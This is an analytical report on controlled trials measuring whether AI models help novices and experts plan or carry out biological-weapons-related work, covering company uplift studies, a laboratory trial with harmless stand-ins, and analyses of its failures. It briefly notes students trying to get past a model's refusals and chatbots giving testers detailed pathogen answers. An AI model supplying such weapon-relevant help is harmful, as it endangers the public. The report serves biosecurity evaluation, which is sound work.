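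OpenAI ran a larger study, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Everyone did five tasks, which together covered the stages from the first idea for a weapon to its use. The tasks involved different organisms, so nobody could join the answers into one plan. Specialists graded the answers blind.

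With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 also reached 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had chosen as concerning. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons it had made. This adjustment is standard because dozens of comparisons will produce a few large differences by luck. However, OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without it.

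The adjustment reduces false alarms but misses some real effects. OpenAI points out that missing a real effect could do much more harm than a false alarm when the purpose is to warn of a danger. The study had only 25 people in each half of each group, so it could detect only very large effects. It is better evidence that GPT-4 did not greatly change people's answers than that it made no difference.

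In this study, the biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The biologists' larger gain could come from their training, the version they used, or both. The study therefore doesn't establish that models help experts more than beginners, although people sometimes cite it as showing that.

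Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that studies by RAND and OpenAI were so limited that they should be treated as guides for future research, not as definitive findings. The studies are even less informative now because they tested models from 2023.

### Anthropic's trial with novices

Anthropic found a much larger effect when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic calls the participants novices and names the two firms that supplied them, but does not describe their education. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, but Anthropic does not say whether the graders knew which group had written each plan.

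The comparison group averaged 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. But every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic's analysis had suggested that a gain of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable, and that a gain of fivefold or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's gain was 2.53-fold, which was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger and released the model with stricter protections. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether the company's tests supported that decision.

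The small groups are one reason for caution. Anthropic reports the scores for Opus 4 and the comparison group with a plus or minus of 13 percentage points. If that is the usual spread between individuals, and each group had nine people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8-fold to 3.6-fold. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model helped, but not that the gain was below 2.8-fold. It also could not have shown a fivefold gain, because the comparison group scored 25% and a perfect score is only four times that.

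This trial may be one of the measurements behind Amodei's statement that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. If so, "likelihood of success" overstates the result, because the trial measured the share of points participants earned on a rubric, and that share more than doubled. Anthropic says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate uplift in practice, and that it is not sure how results on paper translate to the real world. It also calls text-based trials much weaker evidence than real-world scenarios, which involve practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

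Of the developers' published trials, this one comes closest to testing the case of Amodei's graduate. It shows that in mid-2025 a model without safeguards could help novices write much better plans, but the plans still weren't good enough. Models have improved since then, so a repeat with a 2026 model might produce a plan with no critical failure. Anthropic's later trials have mostly tested people with doctorates. That makes sense for the company because it already applies the protections meant for novices, but it leaves the public without an updated answer about what novices can do.

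### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 by asking PhD-level experts to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult task in virology. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric that could record up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic gives the results alongside those for two earlier models:

| Model | Average score with the model | Average critical failures | Gain over that trial's comparison group |
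|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 9.57 | 1.32-fold |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 8.36 | 1.82-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97-fold |

Anthropic had decided in advance that a gain of more than twofold, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. It describes both thresholds as highly conservative. Opus 4.5 met neither, but an average score one percentage point higher would have passed the first. Anthropic does not give the number of participants, so readers cannot tell whether the difference between the 1.97-fold gain and the twofold threshold is meaningful.

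The time limit also made a difference. Both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, twice as long as in the Opus 4 trial, and the comparison group's score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. If the extra time helped both groups equally, it accounts for more than a third of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. Anthropic was right to compare Opus 4.5 with the group that had the same four days, because using the earlier group would have raised the apparent gain to about 2.4-fold.

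A modest change in the average number of critical failures can make a big difference to the chance of a sound protocol. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, about 1 protocol in 76,000 would contain none when the average was 8.36, and about 1 in 1,100 when it was 5.8. These figures are only illustrative, because real failures are not independent: a skilled author avoids several at once. Researchers should report the best plans as well as the average, because the rare best cases can improve quickly while the average improves slowly.

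Anthropic continued these trials with later models. The contents list of its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes one trial on virology protocols and another on creative biology. In the tests for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with a model reportedly averaged 0.64, about 1.7 times the 0.37 average for those with only the internet. Reportedly, 33 people took part.

According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, people using that model in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. If Anthropic kept the same rubric, 4.3 is below the 4.5 that it had earlier called an important signal. But people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so some of these differences may come from who happened to be in each group.

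Nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview also went through a trial of catastrophic scenarios, where assessors judged no plan both "highly uplifted and likely to succeed". That wording excludes any plan that was likely to succeed but got little help from the model, although even the best plans were reportedly not fully viable.

Anthropic has become less confident since then. *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, records its view that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model did not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such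 weapons.

These results fit the argument that models help people who already have training, but they do not show that experts gain more than novices. With Opus 4 and a two-day limit, novices gained 38 percentage points and experts about 22, but the two groups had different tasks and rubrics, so the gains are not directly comparable.

Experts with doctorates still made several critical mistakes on paper with a model's help, so a graduate without biology training would probably do no better on the same task. But Anthropic chose a hard task to represent highly specialised knowledge, so the experts' failures are weak evidence about how the graduate would do on an easier route to serious harm, if one exists.

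### Specialists who question the models

Developers also hire specialists to question a model for a few days and report their concerns. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days testing Opus 4 with and without safeguards. They found that the model substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made critical errors that, according to Anthropic, would have stopped "many actors". Those actors presumably include novices, who are least able to recognise an error.

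Anthropic hired one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity to judge whether Opus 4 would help other experts develop novel threats. After two days of testing, Anthropic concluded that the model was unlikely to help them to a substantially concerning degree. Six months later, an expert questioned Opus 4.5, also over two days. Unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas that the expert found credible, and Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign. One expert's impressions can reveal a new ability before a formal trial does, but another expert might have reached a different view.

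In April 2026, The New York Times published interviews with biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. According to a summary by SFist, a San Francisco news site, the experts said that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed answers about obtaining, modifying and using pathogens. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said of one chatbot, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." The chatbot's developer added safeguards after his test, but Relman considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt said that some chatbots combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning.

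Relman and Esvelt are well qualified to judge whether an answer is dangerous, but their examples do not measure uplift. No comparison group tried to find the same information with a search engine. The experts also knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, so a novice might have got less from the same chatbot. Newspapers are also most likely to report the most alarming exchanges, and readers never learn how many useless or wrong answers the testers received.

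Relman's remark still matters because a common reason for doubting that novices could succeed is that they don't know what to ask. A chatbot that raises the next problem unprompted could partly make up for that. Researchers could test this by checking whether novices' plans covered problems they had never asked about.

In 2025, Esvelt also published a small controlled test in which graduate-trained biologists tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological development. Those with language models did slightly worse than those without, apparently because some false answers from the models misled them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the models are now old. But the test shows how someone can get impressive answers from a model and still find no benefit when comparing groups with and without one.

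Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the New York Times that the chatbots' answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. They acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards. Some evidence supports the claim that the information was public. In its 2024 study, OpenAI found that a quick search already turned up detailed methods and troubleshooting advice, and RAND's highest-scoring team relied heavily on published papers.

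But Anthropic's own novice trial shows why public availability is not a complete answer. Participants with only the public internet scored 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Even if every fact was public, the model gave people something the comparison group did not find in two days. The companies' other claim, that the answers do not enable real-world harm, is consistent with the critical failures in every plan. It is harder to reconcile with their decisions to add safeguards because they could not rule out such harm.

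RAND's 2024 trial found no significant effect, but in a 2025 RAND publication, Brent and McKelvey argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Models had improved by then, but the methods also differed. Examples can show what guidance a model gives, though only a trial can show whether people succeed more often because of it. Relman says there is no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026.

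### What outsiders can check

Few developers have published trials of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with one. Meta reportedly said in 2025 that it had run a trial with novices for its Llama 4 models, but gave no results. OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-Rosalind-6 scored the model's own answers rather than plans written by people using it.

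Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results as sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Opus 4.5 over one week. Anthropic describes what CAISI examined but gives none of its findings, so readers can't tell whether CAISI's testers agreed with Anthropic.

The company also chooses the task and decides what the result means. In the novice trial, the score was within Anthropic's acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit and tightened its protections. Six months later, it did not move Opus 4.5 to the next level of protection, although the expert trial's result was even closer to its limit. Both decisions may be right, because the limits had different purposes and Anthropic considered other tests as well. But they show that interpreting the scores takes a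 lot of judgment, and outsiders cannot examine the plans to see how close any came to working.

The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable model passes most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, so a researcher who put such questions to the public product would mostly be testing the older model. This may be a sensible safeguard, but it means independent researchers need Anthropic's permission to measure what its best model can do.

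Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because taking part in these studies teaches people something about making biological threats. OpenAI limited its study to 100 people for this reason. It also checked participants for criminal records and made them sign confidentiality agreements. A larger trial or an independent repeat by another laboratory would give a more reliable answer but would spread the information further.

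Without describing any plan, developers could still report how many people were in each group, what training they had, whether the graders worked blind, and how widely the scores varied. The most useful figure would be the number of plans with no critical failure, with and without the model. Trusted outside graders could also rescore a sample of the plans. Anthropic has reason to want such checks, since it rated its own test of weapons knowledge unreliable because of the human grading. On that test, the newer Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions, and the older Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18.

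Even full disclosure would not show whether the people who wrote the plans could carry them out. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the Financial Times that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take slow, costly laboratory experiments.

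## What happened when novices worked in a laboratory

The written trials don't show whether novices could carry out the plans they wrote. In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest test of this so far. Novices with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices with only the internet, although they got further with most individual steps. So few people in either group finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect.

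### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total.

The five tasks modelled viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Cell culture (keeping living cells healthy outside the body) and tasks B and C formed the core sequence. The other two were a warm-up exercise in basic technique and a measurement task near the end. The researchers used harmless stand-ins and chose materials for the tasks that did not combine into anything dangerous.

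Participants received goals but no methods. They had to find a procedure, work out what the equipment did, and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff supervised safety but gave no technical advice.

The group with models could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. At the start, these were much the same models that Zhang and colleagues used in their written study. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, so the groups did not differ in training.

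For the internet group, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for task C because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They did this before learning who was in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group.

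Two foundations and the developers' Frontier Model Forum funded the study. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. Staff from several developers also helped with the design. These companies have a stake in the result, but advance registration and blind judging leave little room for anyone to influence it.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the core sequence, which meant passing cell culture, task B and task C.

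Five beginners with no AI and no teacher completed three demanding laboratory tasks in 156 hours or less, which counts against the idea that beginners can't do such work. A standard calculation puts the true success rate under these conditions between about 3% and 14% with the internet alone. With AI models, it was probably between 2% and 13%.

Chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups. If models made no difference and everyone had a 6% chance of finishing, a group of 77 would have about five finishers on average, but luck would usually put the number anywhere from one to nine. If three more of the 153 participants had finished, all of them in the group with models, the result would have been 7 against 5, and models would have seemed to raise the number of finishers by 40% rather than lower it slightly.

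The researchers had expected many more successes. When they decided how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At those rates, about 14 people would have finished in the first group and 31 in the second, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. Active Site says the result surprised many experts, who had expected the models to help more.

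Most of the shortfall came from tasks B and C. The researchers had assumed a 53% pass rate for cell culture without models, which was close to the actual rate. For task B they had assumed 58.5%, but fewer than one person in five passed.

Low success rates reduce a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90% power. Because so few participants finished, they estimate that they had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing (an odds ratio of 2), which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If models had an effect of that size, a trial like this would miss it nearly two times out of three. Even if models tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, it would miss the effect more than a quarter of the time.

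The result rules out a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to about 7 points in favour of models. The gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for is far outside that range. Giving novices a model in mid-2025 did not make even one in five of them capable of this work, though a gain of a few points remains possible.

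### Results on each task

| Task | Passed with the internet alone | Passed with models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Task B (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Task C (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The cell culture result came closest to significance. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur about 6 times in 100, just above the usual cutoff of 5. The test was only for whether models improved performance, and a test that also covered worse performance would have given weaker evidence of a benefit.

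The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Of these, 79.7% of those with models passed cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Comparing only people who stayed can mislead if those who left one group differ from those who left the other, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12).

A larger worry is that Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and, unlike OpenAI in its 2024 study, did not adjust for the number of tests. They argue that an adjustment would be too strict because each task represents a distinct skill. Without one, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The cell culture result is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that models helped.

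Models also seem to have saved time on cell culture. Participants took an average of about 33 days to pass with models and 39 without, counting the full length of the trial for those who never passed. Successful participants typically needed three attempts with models and four without. On the warm-up exercise, they needed five with models and eight without.

Cell culture showed the clearest benefit, which is surprising because it was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. That benefit gives some support to Amodei's view that a model can help with practical know-how. More than half of the internet group still learned cell culture, which supports SecureBio's view that people can pick up some laboratory skills in weeks without a teacher.

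### The same people tended to succeed

This trial illustrates the first section's warning against multiplying average success rates from separate tasks. Nine people in the internet group passed task C. If passing B had been unrelated to passing C, one or two of them would also have passed B, but at least five did, since five people completed all three core tasks. In the group with models, 14 people passed C, and again more of them passed B than expected from the average rate.

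A few novices were evidently much better at this work than the rest, perhaps because they were more careful, more persistent or quicker to learn. The average novice's chance of success is therefore a poor guide to how the most able would do, and a person trying to make a weapon would depend on their own ability. But the few people with the motive may not be among the few with the aptitude.

Task B held back many participants who used models and had done well on other tasks. Only 4 of the 14 who passed C completed the core sequence. Since participants had to pass cell culture before attempting C, the other ten must have failed to pass B. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave wrong advice on task B.

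### Getting further without finishing

A pass or fail result doesn't distinguish someone who almost completed a task from someone who never began, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead on every step except the final step of task B. Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead on 16.

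A lead at 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent tests, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few able people can therefore put their group ahead at every step. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

Before the trial, the researchers had also chosen a milestone short of full success for each task. A larger share of participants with models than without reached it in cell culture (75% against 65%), task B (29% against 24%) and the measurement task (18% against 9%). In task C, 13% of each group reached it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

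Partial progress would not produce a weapon, but it could be an early sign of uplift if people who got further would have finished with more time. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could start task C. Half the group with models had passed it by day 31, while half the internet group still had not by day 45, when less than two weeks remained. A longer trial might have turned this lead into more completed sequences, but some people may have been stuck on a step that extra weeks would not have helped them pass.

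### The estimate from all the tasks together

Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together, treating them as related examples of laboratory work and allowing for differences in skill between people. Unlike the main result, which is based on nine finishers, this analysis can use the many successes on easier tasks.

For a typical task of this kind, the analysis estimates that models multiply the chance of success by 1.42. If its assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74, a moderate loss, and 2.62, a large gain (the 95% credible interval). The analysis puts the chance of some benefit at 85.5%.

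The estimated gain for the three core tasks together is 1.32-fold, although the raw ratio was 0.79, a slight loss. The estimate is higher because it assumes that help on the other tasks is evidence of help on the core sequence. The assumption is reasonable, but the tasks with the most successes were the warm-up and cell culture, and AI models may help less with harder work. If the estimate is right, models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or about two more finishers in every hundred novices.

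The researchers did this analysis after they knew how few people had finished. Such analyses deserve extra caution because researchers can try several methods and keep the one with the most interesting answer. Hong and colleagues tried four versions, chose the one that best predicted data left out of the calculation, and published all four, which gave broadly similar overall estimates. Even so, 1.42 is better treated as a prediction to test in the next trial than as a finding.

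Amodei's figure for mid-2025 was a doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success. The interval from this trial, which used models from the same period, includes a doubling but not a tripling. He may have had written tasks in mind.

In Zhang and colleagues' written study, similar models made novices about 3.5 times as accurate. If models had had the same relative effect in the laboratory, about 18 people with models would have completed the core sequence, rather than the four who did.

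### What it says about the STEM graduate

Roughly 49 of the 153 participants (32%) came from STEM fields outside biology. Most participants were undergraduates, and only 22 held a bachelor's or master's degree, so the trial included few graduates from those fields.

Hong and colleagues did not compare participants by field of study, so there is no separate result for STEM graduates. They did look for groups that gained more from models than others, but only on cell culture, where there were enough successes. They found no clear differences in uplift by earlier biology experience, earlier use of language models, nonverbal reasoning or use of YouTube.

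Such a comparison would have been too imprecise to help much. With about 25 non-biology STEM students per group and a 6% success rate, one or two people in each group would have completed the core sequence. Even on cell culture, the margin of error would have been about 27 percentage points either way, twice the gap between the groups in the whole trial.

Participants' odds of success at cell culture nearly doubled with each additional 15 points on a nonverbal reasoning test, while earlier biology experience made almost no difference. This is indirect evidence that a physics graduate might do about as well as a biology student who has barely worked in a laboratory. But nearly everyone in the trial had little experience, so we can't tell from it how much a year or two of training would help.

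The participants were also a capable group. The 127 who took the reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, against a norm of 100. Most STEM graduates would probably be similarly capable, but the average person with a grievance might not be.

By chance, 15 people in the model group had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 7 in the internet group. If a degree helped, the imbalance should have favored the model group, so it cannot explain why fewer people in that group finished.

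### What the trial made easier and harder

Several conditions were easier than anything a person working alone would face:

- **A stocked laboratory.** Participants did not have to obtain equipment or materials, or set up a place to work.
- **Separate tasks.** They never had to join the work into one project, so a hidden flaw in one task could not ruin the next. Task B was also simpler than the real work it represented.
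- **An easier product.** Active Site says the harmless stand-in virus is generally considered simpler to make than a common disease-causing one.
- **Pay and no secrecy.** People earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, with no risk of arrest.

Other conditions were harder:

- **Limited hours.** Participants had 156 hours at most and could not study the subject outside the sessions. The measurement task opened only in the 23rd session.
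- **No outside help.** They could read online forums but not post questions, and they could not email or message anyone.
- **A fixed set of tools.** The model group had general chatbots from three companies, and no AI tools built specially for biology.
- **A fixed set of tasks.** Someone with their own goal could look for an easier route, while these participants had to pass the tasks they were given.

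The 5% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how often a novice would complete a real project. The trial's easy conditions removed whole stages, and a person who fails at any of those stages never reaches the work that the trial tested. More time would help a determined person, but they would still need a laboratory.

The effect on measured uplift is harder to predict. Finding suppliers, choosing equipment and planning a project depend mostly on information, and Anterola and colleagues expect models to help most with that kind of work. Leaving out those stages could make models look less useful than they would be. Not having novices combine the tasks might make models look more useful than they would be, if novices with models would have trouble noticing that an earlier step had gone wrong.

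The hourly wage also kept people coming. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions despite frequent failures. The trial's results can't show whether someone working alone, with no pay and no fixed schedule, would give up sooner than the participants or be far more committed.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research, ran a much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten of the laboratory's employees, none with laboratory experience in biology, each had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024.

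On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least that favourable to it would occur about one time in four. After the second attempt, the totals were four people with the model and three without it. Chemical tests then confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without it.

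The pilot's results are hard to interpret because an expert offered help when participants got stuck, for example with writing another question for the model. This let the researchers see more of the procedure, but it also meant that nobody relied only on the internet or the model. The help probably raised success in both groups and may have hidden part of the difference between them.

The researchers' observations may be more useful than the scores. In early practice runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could speak and take input from a camera. The researchers had expected spoken and visual guidance to suit beginners, but people found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to fix that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

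These observations suggest a weakness in Amodei's comparison with technical support. A support worker usually knows which machine the caller has, but a general chatbot may not know what equipment a novice is using, and the novice may not realise that the chatbot's instructions are for a different machine. Newer models are probably better at reading images, so the observation about red buttons may already be out of date.

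The Los Alamos researchers would prefer uplift studies to keep detailed records of where people go wrong and how they use the model. They conclude that these studies should not aim mainly for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the trials are too small. Detailed records can show why a model helps or fails, but they cannot replace a comparison between groups. The Active Site trial collected both kinds of evidence, which is one reason its results are more useful than the pilot's.

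Both studies recruited only beginners, so neither can test the argument that people with some laboratory training benefit more from models, or benefit sooner. Active Site has suggested running the same kind of trial with doctoral students.

### What the UK institute found

In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported results that sound more alarming. They appeared in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends from its tests of AI models. Until then, it had mostly shared results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

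Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, with a model, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The institute, which used a real laboratory in its testing, also found in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI help.

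The almost fivefold gain is in writing a protocol, not in carrying one out. The protocols were tested in a laboratory, which gives stronger evidence than judges' scores because a protocol that reads well may still fail. But the result is more like those of the written studies than that of the Active Site trial, and a large gain in planning is consistent with a small gain in laboratory work. The importance of the fivefold figure also depends on the starting rate.

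The finding that novices "can succeed" is also consistent with the Active Site trial, where four people completed the core sequence with models and five completed it without them. That some novices succeed with a model is not by itself evidence of uplift.

The British findings come from a government body that does not sell AI models, and they agree with Anthropic's novice trial, in which people wrote much better plans with a model. Together, these results are strong evidence that models add something to what a novice can find online. They are much weaker evidence that the typical novice could then carry out a plan.

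### No published trial with 2026 models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026. On 6 November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The best laboratory evidence about current models therefore comes from trials of models that were leading in mid-2025.

This gap is serious because models have since improved on written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test. But nobody can convert that improvement into a laboratory success rate, because models already did better than most experts on that test in mid-2025, and novices who used them in the trial still finished no more often than novices who did not.

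Laboratory trials are slow compared with the release of new models. METR says four people worked on this one for more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which METR says is similar to what some well-known biology benchmarks cost to create. METR thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials, and proposes about two a year. On that schedule, a follow-up with newer models could have been available by now.

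METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A repeat of the trial at the same size, with about 75 people in each group, would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting a gain that large if the success rate without models stayed at 6.6%. Detecting the two-point gain that the combined analysis suggests for the core sequence would require about 2,000 people in each group.

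## Whether wrong advice or missing skill held the novices back

Models helped novices little in the Active Site trial in 2025, although they already did well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Until someone tests newer models with novices in a laboratory, what the trial implies about those models depends on why the earlier ones helped so little.

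### Three explanations

Wrong advice from the models may have held the novices back. If so, novices should succeed more often as soon as models give better answers, even with no more skill, and the trial's result would be outdated once such models replaced the ones it tested.

The novices may instead have used the models badly, by asking vague questions, leaving out details or trusting wrong answers. If so, training in how to use them would have raised success even with the 2025 models, and newer models would help untrained people only if they handled poor questions better.

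The obstacle may instead have been the hands-on work, since someone who knows exactly what to do can still spoil a sample. If so, few people in either group would finish if the trial were run again with newer models, and extra weeks of practice would help them more than a better model would.

All three explanations could be true of different people, or of the same person at different steps, but they explain slightly different results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low success in both groups to hard tasks, limited time and a lack of laboratory experience, which is a good explanation of why so few people finished. Wrong advice from models could explain why the group using them did no better than the internet group, but not why the internet group mostly failed.

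The choice between these explanations matters because models can improve at giving advice much faster than people can gain hands-on skill.

### Recounting one step

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants had done, and read their conversations with the models. Much of their analysis concerns one step of task B, the core task that only 12 of the 77 people with models passed.

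In this step, participants had to work out which of the supplied materials to combine, and by what method, before starting the laboratory work. They could do this entirely at a computer, so poor manual skill could not cause a mistake. The team chose this step because the rest of the task depended on it and because participants' notebooks showed what they had used. The team also expected a model to get it right if the user supplied enough context.

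In the original analysis, Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, so this step looked easy. Since only 12 passed the task, the other 44 seemed to have failed in the lab, which implied a 21% success rate there. On those figures, missing skill looked like the main problem.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials at once, with the right ones among them. A student who circles every option in a multiple-choice question has also circled the correct one. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had actually used in their last attempt. This is how the 77 people divide on the new count:

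| Result on task B, among people with models | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method but did not pass | 17 |
| Passed | 12 |

Only 33 people had chosen the right materials, and 29 of them had also chosen a method that would work. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, about twice the original figure.

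Of the 65 people who did not pass, 31 had taken an approach that could not work, however skilled they were. Another 17 had a workable approach and still failed. The remaining 17 never requested materials, and some of them may have left the trial, since 13 did not meet its attendance requirement.

### Why 41% is an upper estimate

The 41% figure covers only people who got the computer step right. It probably overstates how well the 31 people with an unworkable approach would have done in the laboratory with the right one. The same people tended to succeed across the trial's tasks, so those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. If none of the 31 would have succeeded even with the right approach, the rate for all 60 people who requested materials would be 20%, almost the same as the original estimate.

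Using each person's last attempt could also make the laboratory work look easier than it was. Suppose someone chose the right materials, made a mistake in the laboratory, blamed the materials and switched to the wrong ones. The new count would record that person as having chosen wrongly, although poor technique caused the first failure. If 10 of the 31 had done this, the success rate among people who ever tried a workable approach would be 12 out of 39, or 31%.

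The numbers are small, too. With 12 successes in 29, the usual 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 26% to 59%.

But some of the 17 people who failed with a workable approach may have followed bad advice about the laboratory work itself. Their failures would then reflect the models' bad advice as much as their own lack of skill. The pass mark was also strict, because participants had to make two products without errors. Twenty-two people with models reached the task's milestone, which required at least one product with few or no errors, so ten of them did the hands-on work reasonably well at least once but didn't pass.

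### How much right advice could have changed

If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the lab work, about 25 would have passed task B instead of 12. That is 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the internet group, so correct advice on a single step could have produced substantial uplift instead of none.

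This estimate is generous because it uses the upper figure for bench success, but 32% is still far below the 58.5% that the researchers had expected from people with the internet alone. Wrong advice on this step can explain why models didn't improve results on task B, but it can't explain most of the gap between the novices' expected and actual results.

The effect on the whole core sequence is harder to estimate. Fourteen people with models passed task C, but ten of them did not pass task B. If about 41% of those ten had passed B with better advice, roughly four more people would have finished, for a total of 8 out of 77 (10%). If all ten had passed, 14 would have finished (18%). That would have been significantly better than the internet group's 6.6% and would have reversed the trial's main finding, although more than four in five participants with models would still have failed.

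Both figures leave task C as it was. Better advice there might have raised the total further.

### Bad answers or bad questions

The 31 people with an unworkable approach may not have gotten it from a model. They might have left out necessary details, ignored a correct answer or never asked. Researchers have to read the conversations to tell whether the model's answers or the participants' questions were at fault.

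Those conversations do show that wrong advice was often to blame. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave wrong answers about the materials for task B. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. Deferring to the model was associated with higher scores in the written study, but here it would have hurt novices whenever the model was wrong.

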